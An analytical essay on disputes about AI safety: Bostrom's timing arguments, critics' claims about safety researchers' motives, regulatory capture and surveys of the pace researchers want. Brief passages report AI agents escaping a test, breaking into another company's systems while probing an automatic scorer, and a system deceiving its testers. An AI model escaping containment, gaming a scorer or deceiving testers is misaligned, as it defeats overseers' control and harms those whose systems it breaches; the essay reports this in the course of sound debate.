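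Nobody knows how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom finds that an early launch is favoured both when progress is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough, and when it is very slow, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. At the death rate he uses, a 50% risk that fell by only 1% a year would be a reason to launch at once.

The highest acceptable risk also depends on the size of the benefit. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, that risk would fall from 97% to 33% in the choice between now and never.

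### Where the case for speed is weakest

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly until AGI is possible and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. Scher and colleagues would object that such a system might already be too powerful to control. A company would also have to stop just when its product was most valuable. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone.

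He is also wary of government-imposed pauses, because they might move AI development into military projects or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone. He argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than others, as they have less to lose and more to gain. That is true only if they can get the treatments, and a poor country whose workers were no longer needed might struggle to pay for them. He sets aside most questions about who would benefit.

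The calculation doesn't count future generations. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if they do count, even very long delays could be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers the choice for humanity as a whole. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

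In a note at the top of a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned an analysis of the best timing for reducing existential risk, but he set it aside and might never write it.

In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, one critic predicted that people would ignore such caveats and quote the surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI better than it fits Bostrom's advice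 to pause before using it.

Most of the lives in Bostrom's calculation depend on better medicine, which might not require superintelligence. He accepts that if weaker AI produced treatments for ageing, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. For example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, when it would be much safer. Such medical research would not require AI that could automate all human labour.

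## What critics say safety researchers want

Critics of AI safety give two conflicting accounts of what its researchers want. AI ethicists and some journalists say safety researchers want the same future as the AI companies. Some investors and AI scientists say the researchers want to stop AI, or to protect the leading companies from competition.

Each group of critics can find real examples because each looks at different people. Anthropic builds frontier models, while MIRI wants governments to ban them, so a critic who treats either organisation as typical of the field will be wrong about the other.

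Critics also mix claims about motives with claims about effects. A company can give an honest warning that also helps it sell its product, and someone can give a true warning for selfish reasons. Effects are easier to test than motives, which show only indirectly, for example in what people wrote before they had anything to gain or what they gave up for their views.

| Claim | Kind | What could test it |
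|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers want a technological utopia | Motive | Their early writings, and surveys of their hopes |
| They think AGI is inevitable | Belief | Whether they try to prevent it |
| Their warnings advertise AI | Effect | Whether investors or customers pay more after hearing them |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Effect | Experiments on what people worry about |
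| They want to halt progress | Motive | Surveys of the pace they would choose |
| Their proposals protect leading companies | Effect | Which companies the rules would burden |

### Utopian motives

In April 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published a paper in the journal First Monday on why companies are trying to build AGI. They attributed these efforts to seven overlapping ideologies, which they called the TESCREAL "bundle".

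| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | An early form of transhumanism, committed to perpetual progress and now mostly defunct |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman machine intelligence will arrive fairly soon and transform the world |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and spread through space |
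| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better; Yudkowsky founded the community |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and argument to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres based *The TESCREAL Bundle* on leading figures' writings, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that transhumanism grew out of eugenics and that discriminatory attitudes, including an obsession with IQ, remain common among believers. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres gives the example of Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

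Torres connects these ideas to AI companies. Believers picture a future of abundance and immortality in which trillions of "posthumans" live among the stars, and they see AGI as the most direct route to it. Rich believers funded efforts to build AGI. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Other believers began to fear that AGI would kill everyone before that future arrived, and longtermists pioneered AI safety to prevent this. Torres says Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, disagree about the danger but share the goal.

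Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits.

There is strong evidence that the field's founders have had utopian hopes. Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to bring about the Singularity, he and Soares still want humanity's descendants to explore the stars, and Bostrom has written a book about life after humanity has solved its practical problems. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the field. Hinton, Bengio and Russell came to AI safety from academic computer science, and it is impossible to tell from texts by a few leaders how many other researchers share their hopes.

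Torres's definition also makes the group look more uniform than it is, because it counts anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies as a "TESCREAList". Suppose effective altruists persuade a doctor to spend a tenth of her salary on malaria nets, and she also enjoys reading a rationalist forum. She would qualify even if she found immortality and space colonies absurd.

Brennan makes this objection at length in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan grants that the concept helps outsiders see assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, such as that human minds aren't special and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But shared hopes for the far future are a poor guide to views on AI policy, just as knowing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections doesn't help anyone predict how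 they will vote on taxes. Two people may want the same future, and one may still oppose a way of reaching it that he expects to end in disaster.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the acronym TESCREAL from the left. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discuss its flaws and what an alternative futurism might look like. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, they call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They don't speak for AI safety, but Hughes's institute promotes transhumanism, so they aren't neutral about the "T" in TESCREAL. "Conspiracy theory" is also unfair to the parts of the paper that rely on what people openly wrote and funded. Their point about incompatible tenets is stronger, because an effective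 altruist who wants to end malaria and a cosmist who wants to leave biology behind would fund very different things.

Another reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the critics' historical method to the critics themselves, tracing their language to twentieth-century Christian arguments about whether people can build heaven on Earth. Neither history settles much, because the origins of an idea don't show whether it is true or what the people who hold it now want.

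Torres's most serious charge is that longtermists would harm people alive today to protect an enormous future population. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, and the 1.3 billion people in poverty today look negligible compared with that number. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough must survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because then there would still be a chance of reaching the stars.

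Yudkowsky's answer does put the species before most of the people in it, but the case for AI safety does not depend on this reasoning. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it long before 2100, early enough to threaten people alive now. Brennan adds that large effective-altruist funders split their money between helping people now and protecting future generations. Anyone can check this in the funders' grant records, so it is better evidence than a philosopher's thought experiment.

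Torres and Yudkowsky are closer on policy than the acronym suggests. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky also wants a ban, but hopes humanity will one day be able to lift it.

### One community or several

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make a more limited claim than Gebru and Torres. They studied how the field forms and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community with shared values and ways of deciding what is true.

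They begin with an imaginary computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a student group, decides to spend her career reducing the risks of AI, and takes a job building language models. Such careers are common, which helps explain why outsiders find it hard to tell safety researchers from the companies they work for. But the student takes the job because she fears what AI might do. Her work might speed AI up, but that would be an effect of taking the job rather than her reason for taking it.

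Money also helped to hold the community together. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations, until his exchange went bankrupt. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts AI safety grants from another funder, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the field's purpose much as its members would. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes them as saying that practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning. They mostly criticize how the community reaches its beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports their finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has an outsized influence on policy, and risks becoming a monoculture.

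People close to the field have similar worries, including the researcher who called the Summit on Existential Security an echo chamber. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths. Insularity is a good reason to give less weight to their agreement about dates or risks, but it isn't evidence of hidden aims. Some readers of the same forum work at Anthropic and others protest outside it, so the word "community" fits their forums and conferences better than their politics.

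### Whether AGI is inevitable

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the research institute that Gebru founded, wrote *The AI Con* (2025). They divide people who make large claims about AI into "boosters", who expect a paradise, and "doomers", who expect a catastrophe. According to Voices of VR's summary of the book, the two groups are alike because both assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable.

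"Inevitable" can mean that AGI will arrive if nobody stops it, or that it will arrive whatever anybody does. Many safety researchers believe the first. The AI Futures Project, for instance, gives its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI by much. But people who draft treaties and organise protests to prevent superintelligence must think it can be prevented.

Mechanize's founders, who are not safety researchers, argue that full automation will come whatever people want. Safety staff at AI companies make a weaker claim, that if they stopped, somebody else would carry on. Bender and Hanna's charge is partly fair when applied to these staff, because a company that reasons this way every year will never find a reason to stop. But some safety staff signed the employees' letter of July 2026, which assumes that governments can help slow AI down.

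Critics also make a factual charge, that doomers overrate AI. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna say the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality", according to Publishers Weekly. One of their examples is the "driverless" taxi that usually needs help from a remote driver. The science journalist Adam Becker argues similarly in *More Everything Forever*. According to Keen On America, he regards fears of superintelligence as science fiction and thinks people overrate language models, though he grants that the models have some value.

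*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, according to Eye magazine, and some of its doubts have since become harder to defend. METR found in 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A writer in The Wire Science saw no obvious path from existing models to an AI that could get round every effort to contain it. OpenAI's agents have since escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. People did contain them, and the incident fell far short of AI taking over the world, but critics can no longer dismiss the danger just by saying that AI systems only predict the next word.

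### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product might end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Gebru and Torres add that such warnings make the companies look responsible. In Jaiswal's summary, companies that build AGI can call themselves AI safety organisations while selling unsafe products and gathering power. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute DAIR, accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

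The writer in The Wire Science compares AI companies to a Dr Frankenstein who holds the pitchfork himself, and suggests they warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so costs far less than fixing the harms their products already do. A reviewer of *The AI Con* in Scroll.in writes that visions of doom and paradise dominate the debate and leave technology companies in control of AI's future.

This account of why safety researchers worry gets the order of events wrong. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger in 2002, two decades before ChatGPT, when his institute had no product to sell. Some people have also given up money or influence to speak. When the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested in 2023 that big technology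 companies were promoting the fear of extinction, Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could talk about it freely. MIRI's proposed treaty would also forbid the product that critics say the warnings advertise.

The charge is more plausible against the companies. An executive may sincerely fear AI and still notice that investors like to hear how powerful it is, and nobody can separate the two motives by reading his essays. An experimenter could, however, measure the effect of such warnings on investors by showing them two descriptions of the same company, only one of which includes a warning about extinction, and comparing how much they would pay for its shares.

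In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, the political scientist Dave Karpf recommends "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", Becker's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A useful idiot serves somebody else's purposes without meaning to, so the title implies that they help the companies by mistake, which doesn't require bad motives. The publisher of Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) makes a stronger charge in its description of the book, that visions of space colonies and superintelligence are really about oligarchic power. But the description names Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, who run companies and are not safety researchers.

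Talk of extinction seems to be a rather poor way to win over the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises when a message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Talk of extinction could still affect investors, who want to know different things from voters.

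### Present workers and the distraction claim

In their chapter on employment, "Leisure for Me, Gig Work for Thee", Bender and Hanna argue that employers use AI to weaken workers even when it does the work badly. They cite the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, whose members feared that film studios would use AI to undercut them. Gebru and Torres say that the race to build AGI already exploits workers, and that its environmental costs fall most heavily on marginalised people.

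The critics are right that AI safety gives low priority to present working conditions. For example, the safety plans described so far hardly mention the pay of people who label training data. The critics could also cite Sterri and Skjelbred's suggestion that people who want a ban might have reason to let workers suffer, though these two philosophers do not speak for the field.

Safety researchers do not ignore workers, however. Drago and Laine's essays and the work on gradual disempowerment are largely about what happens to people whose labour nobody needs. Yudkowsky, the most prominent doomer, has made much the same point about employers as Bender and Hanna. According to HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025), he said in October 2025 that AI companies were spending $500 billion on data centres to sell employers subscriptions at $2,000 a month, not to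 sell $20 subscriptions to the public. At that price an AI system would cost $24,000 a year, less than most full-time office workers in rich countries earn.

He and the critics disagree mostly about timing. Bender and Hanna think that AI does workers' jobs badly and that bosses use it anyway, whereas safety researchers worry most about AI that does those jobs well.

Critics also argue that warnings about the distant future draw attention away from the harms AI is doing now. Becker, quoted in Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, calls AI overlords and posthuman utopias "distractions from the present". AlgorithmWatch argues that treating AGI as humanity's destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic government, the environment or corporate accountability. Bender and Hanna, quoted in Eye magazine, think that people who cared about the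 future of humanity would work to cut carbon emissions instead.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

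Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, they worried more about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job loss than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. She does not seem sympathetic to people who worry about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises her for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

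The title of that post suggests an explanation. Two goods are substitutes if people buy less of one when they buy more of the other, and complements if people buy them together, like coffee and filters. Fears about AI may be complements because they make people distrust AI companies. A voter who learns that an AI system deceived its testers may become more suspicious of the one that screens job applications. A law that forced companies to publish their test results might help with both problems.

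The experiments are weaker evidence about legislators and newspaper editors. Reading a few headlines takes a minute, but a legislator has limited hours for hearings and a newspaper has limited pages. If a committee spends an hour on superintelligence, it can't use that hour to discuss biased hiring software. To find out whether it would otherwise have done so, somebody would have to compare its agendas before and after extinction became a popular subject.

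The $336 million that Open Philanthropy put into AI safety took money from AI ethics only if some of it would otherwise have gone there. A funder worried about extinction might well have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

Researchers may be more divided than the public. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly keep to their own groups, with only fragile links between them. Each side therefore has few chances to correct its beliefs about the other.

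### The wish to halt progress

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argued that people who campaign against AI include both sincere believers and opportunists, like the Baptists and bootleggers who supported Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers supported the ban because they could sell illegal drink at high prices. Andreessen counts chief executives who would profit from AI regulation as bootleggers, and says that people who earn a salary for spreading panic about AI probably are too.

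Andreessen went further that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that slowing AI would cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He blamed several ideas for holding back technology, including "existential risk" and "tech ethics". This in effect groups Yudkowsky with Gebru, whereas Torres groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed Torres's label. According to Torres, Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList".

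Some safety researchers, most clearly those at MIRI and PauseAI, publicly call for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Others disagree, including Anthropic's Amodei, who calls a pause undesirable. The proposed halts would still leave most technology alone, and Aguirre's exempts Tool AI. "Against progress" is therefore a poor description of safety researchers, whom Torres attacks for wanting too much progress.

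The argument about salaries applies to nearly everybody in the debate. A researcher at a safety institute would lose her job if donors stopped worrying about AI, and Andreessen's firm would lose money if governments stopped the companies it invests in from growing. These interests are a reason to check what both say, but they don't show who is right.

The moral argument is stronger. If AI would cure diseases, delaying it means more people die, as Aguirre accepts. Andreessen can call the delay murder only because he thinks AI has almost no chance of killing everyone. In his 2023 essay he reasons that AI isn't alive and has no goals of its own, so it would have no motive to kill people. But safety researchers think AI could be dangerous without being alive, because an AI agent needs only to pursue a goal that its training or instructions gave it. METR found, for example, that the agents that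 attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how an automatic scorer would mark them.

### Whether fear of job loss is a fallacy

Andreessen also argues that people who fear mass unemployment commit the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people. He says that machines make goods cheaper and that people spend what they save on other things, which creates new work.

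Suppose a family spends $600 a year on haircuts and robots cut the bill to $200. The family can spend the $400 it saves on restaurant meals. Barbers lose work, but cooks and waiters gain it, and the family is better off. Something like this has happened with many earlier machines, which is why economists take the argument seriously.

This objection is fair to some warnings. For example, Hinton's warning based on his niece's job relied on the number of letters of complaint staying fixed.

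The argument is much weaker if AI can do everything. If robots can also cook and wait tables for less than people can, the family's $400 goes to the restaurant's owner and the company that makes the robots. Whatever they spend it on, machines will be able to make that more cheaply too. Even if the amount of work grows without limit, there may be little that people can do for a living wage.

Andreessen argues that if machines replaced all existing human labour, productivity would soar and prices would collapse. Entrepreneurs would then invent new industries and hire as many people and AI systems as they could to meet the demand. He may be right about the number of jobs, but safety researchers who make the wage argument are asking what those jobs would pay.

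The best reply on his side is that low wages don't matter if prices fall as fast. If the book-keeper's pay fell from $20 an hour to 20 cents, her income for a 160-hour month would drop from $3,200 to $32. She would be no poorer if everything she bought also became 99% cheaper. But machines can't make more land, so her rent might fall by much less. If it stayed at $1,000 a month, she would need another income however cheap food and clothes became. The disagreement is therefore about land, energy and ownership, and someone can fear for workers' incomes without believing that the amount of work is fixed.

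Low unemployment in December 2026 fits both Andreessen's argument and the view of many safety researchers, who expect the worst effects only when machines can do nearly everything.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. In arguments about AI, it mostly means large companies ask for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. For example, if every new model needed $10 million of safety tests, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would spend half its money.

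In October 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei were lobbying to capture the regulation of the industry. He said that Hinton and Bengio gave ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research, but he did not accuse them of the selfish motive he saw in the executives. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI.

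LeCun's employer gave away its models for anyone to adapt, and had more to lose than its rivals from rules against this. But he was right that some safety proposals would severely restrict open models. MIRI's treaty would ban anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which is freely available. It wouldn't benefit the three executives, though, because their companies would have to stop as well.

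Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same charge against Anthropic alone. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in an essay titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). On 14 October 2025 Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

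Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks's frustration with Anthropic had been building for months before he attacked the company. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the claims and aligned himself with Vice-President JD Vance's views on AI, and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended Anthropic.

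The laws that Anthropic supported are better evidence than statements like these. In September 2025 it backed California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Anthropic was well above that line, and nearly all start-ups were far below it and did not train models large enough for the law to cover. The law was therefore a poor way to burden small rivals.

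Sacks could answer that many separate state laws would still burden a start-up that hoped to grow. SB 53 also required few changes from Anthropic, because the company already published much of what the law demanded, so it might have gained a small advantage over large rivals that did not. These points don't show that Clark was pretending to be afraid, and Anthropic's founders had written about the dangers of AI for years before they had a company to protect.

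A harder test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors. Amodei proposed a waiting period between models in November 2026. It would slow the leading developers most, so a company that cared only about its lead would have little reason to suggest it. But the proposal doesn't restrict Anthropic unless it becomes law, and Anthropic's self-imposed wait is much shorter than the one Amodei proposed.

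## How soon safety researchers say they want AGI

Safety researchers have said what they want in a few surveys, but critics usually infer it from the researchers' writings, funders or employers. Most respondents wanted AI to develop more slowly. In the one survey that offered "never" as an answer to when people should build AGI, most safety researchers did not choose it.

### "Eventually, but not soon"

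*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded.

Field asked when "we should build AGI", defining AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Opinion in industry was more varied, and about 36% wanted rapid development.

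"Eventually, but not soon" covers a wide range of wishes. It could be chosen both by Yudkowsky and Soares, who want superintelligence one day but would accept a delay of 80 years, and by somebody who hopes for AGI in 2040.

Very few safety researchers took part. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of the 111. But the shares he gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, of whom eight worked on safety. He also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Every average he reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

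If five of those seven chose "eventually, but not soon", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all safety researchers who agree with them would run from about 29% to 96%. That interval assumes Field picked the seven at random, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported Field while he ran the survey.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
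|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers were the group most inclined to think existing methods could produce AGI, but most of them wanted to wait for it.

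The three groups disagreed strongly about the dangers of AI but hardly at all about whether safety work slows progress. If one of the seven safety researchers had answered one point higher, their average would have matched the academics' 2.29. People in industry most firmly rejected the statement that safety work slows progress, which is surprising if AI developers think their safety colleagues slow them down.

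These answers are hard to interpret because the statement combines two claims. A safety researcher who thinks her work slows AI down, and is glad that it does, would agree with the first and reject the second. Her answer would not show which claim she was responding to.

Across the whole sample, when people wanted AGI correlated with their beliefs about control. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Field describes two outlooks, one that treats AI as a tool people can control and another that treats it as an agent they can't. People who disagree about when to build AGI may therefore want similar futures but disagree about whether AI can be controlled. Someone persuaded that an off switch would always work might want AGI sooner. The influence could also run the other way, since a programmer who is excited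 about AGI has a motive to believe the off switch would work.

### What safety researchers think their colleagues want

In an earlier, larger survey, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, polled about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that roughly two thirds "seem to support" pausing or slowing AI development. That figure includes both people who want all frontier training to stop and people who would be content if it went a little more slowly.

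Most respondents also rejected the idea that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. They generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also make AI more capable. These views are compatible with wanting a slowdown. For example, a researcher may welcome a method that makes a model both more honest and more useful, and still want her company to wait a year before training the next one.

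AE Studio asked people to answer each question twice, once for themselves and once for what they thought the alignment community believed. Respondents wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, which at the time meant by early 2029. They also predicted that the community would see capabilities and alignment work as incompatible, but most of it did not.

Berg and colleagues found, however, that respondents predicted very accurately which lines of research their colleagues considered promising. One possible explanation for the difference is that people discuss research in papers and at conferences, where they hear from many colleagues, but learn about timelines mostly from the few who write about them often. Those few may well be the people who expect AGI soonest.

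These mistakes can mislead outsiders who try to describe the field. For example, a safety researcher may give a journalist an honest, confident, but wrong answer about what her colleagues want.

The sample was much larger than Field's but no more random. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most were under 30, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. One researcher in the field suspected that the respondents were more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. The organisers replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. That addresses the concern about inexperience, but it doesn't show whether people who wanted a slowdown were more likely to respond.

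The survey was also done before AI was contributing much to AI research. Some respondents may since have come to favour a slowdown more strongly, or given up hope of one.

### The pace other AI researchers prefer

AI researchers in general are more divided. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked researchers in an October 2023 survey what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

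| Preferred pace | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Much faster than now | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster than now | 22.8% |
| The same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower than now | 29.9% |
| Much slower than now | 4.8% |

About 35% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey therefore preferred slower progress, and 38% preferred faster. AE Studio surveyed safety researchers only a few months later, and they seem to have been about twice as likely as other AI researchers to want a slowdown. The comparison is rough because the two surveys worded their questions differently. In AI Impacts' survey, 70% thought society should give safety research a higher priority, so many respondents must have wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress.

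Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten AI researchers said developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. Someone can reject "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with the current speed, so the first group probably includes people who do not want developers to slow down.

The Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 found more support for a slowdown. According to Playtech, 39.2% wanted developers to slow their work on the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace, so at most 20% wanted to go faster.

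About 55% chose a slowdown or a pause, 20 percentage points above AI Impacts' figure from three years earlier. In a random sample of this size, chance could move the result by about ten points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the two polls recruited people differently and asked different questions, and AI Impacts did not offer a pause as an answer. The difference is therefore not reliable evidence that a fifth of AI researchers changed their minds.

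The poll's timing may also have affected some answers. Cybernews questioned people from 1 to 9 October, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon had spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French article on the results, connects them with the tension that followed his resignation.

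Researchers who want a slowdown may not share the AI safety field's main fear, which is misaligned AI. When Cybernews asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose people misusing AI, for example for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, such as economic disruption or the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Respondents who are hopeful about AI but want it to develop more slowly don't fit Andreessen's picture of a campaign against progress by people who panic about AI.

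### What the surveys leave open

None of these questions is about whether people want machines to do all human work. Field's definition of AGI concerns scientific research. A doctor might want such an AI next year because it could find new drugs, but still hope that barbers keep their jobs. Her neighbour might look forward to the end of paid work but want to wait until AI is safe. The doctor would give the earlier date for AGI even though she, unlike her neighbour, wants people to keep their jobs.

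The surveys are evidence against the idea that safety researchers are in a hurry for AGI, or that most of them never want it. But they do little to test the claim that safety researchers want a technological utopia, because they don't show what the researchers hope to do with AGI. Torres could point out that people who want digital minds to spread through space would also choose "eventually, but not soon" if they feared that rushing AGI would kill everyone first.

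"Slower" is also vague. One respondent may want developers to spend an extra month on testing, while another wants a ten-year treaty. Respondents may also disagree about who should slow down. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about a careless rival taking the lead. A researcher could prefer slower progress under that assumption but oppose a law that slowed only her own country.

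AI Impacts' survey also misses the views of people who refused to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to the questions about extinction, but declining also left his view on the pace of progress out of the results. If many sceptics did the same, the true share of AI researchers who want a slowdown is below 35%.

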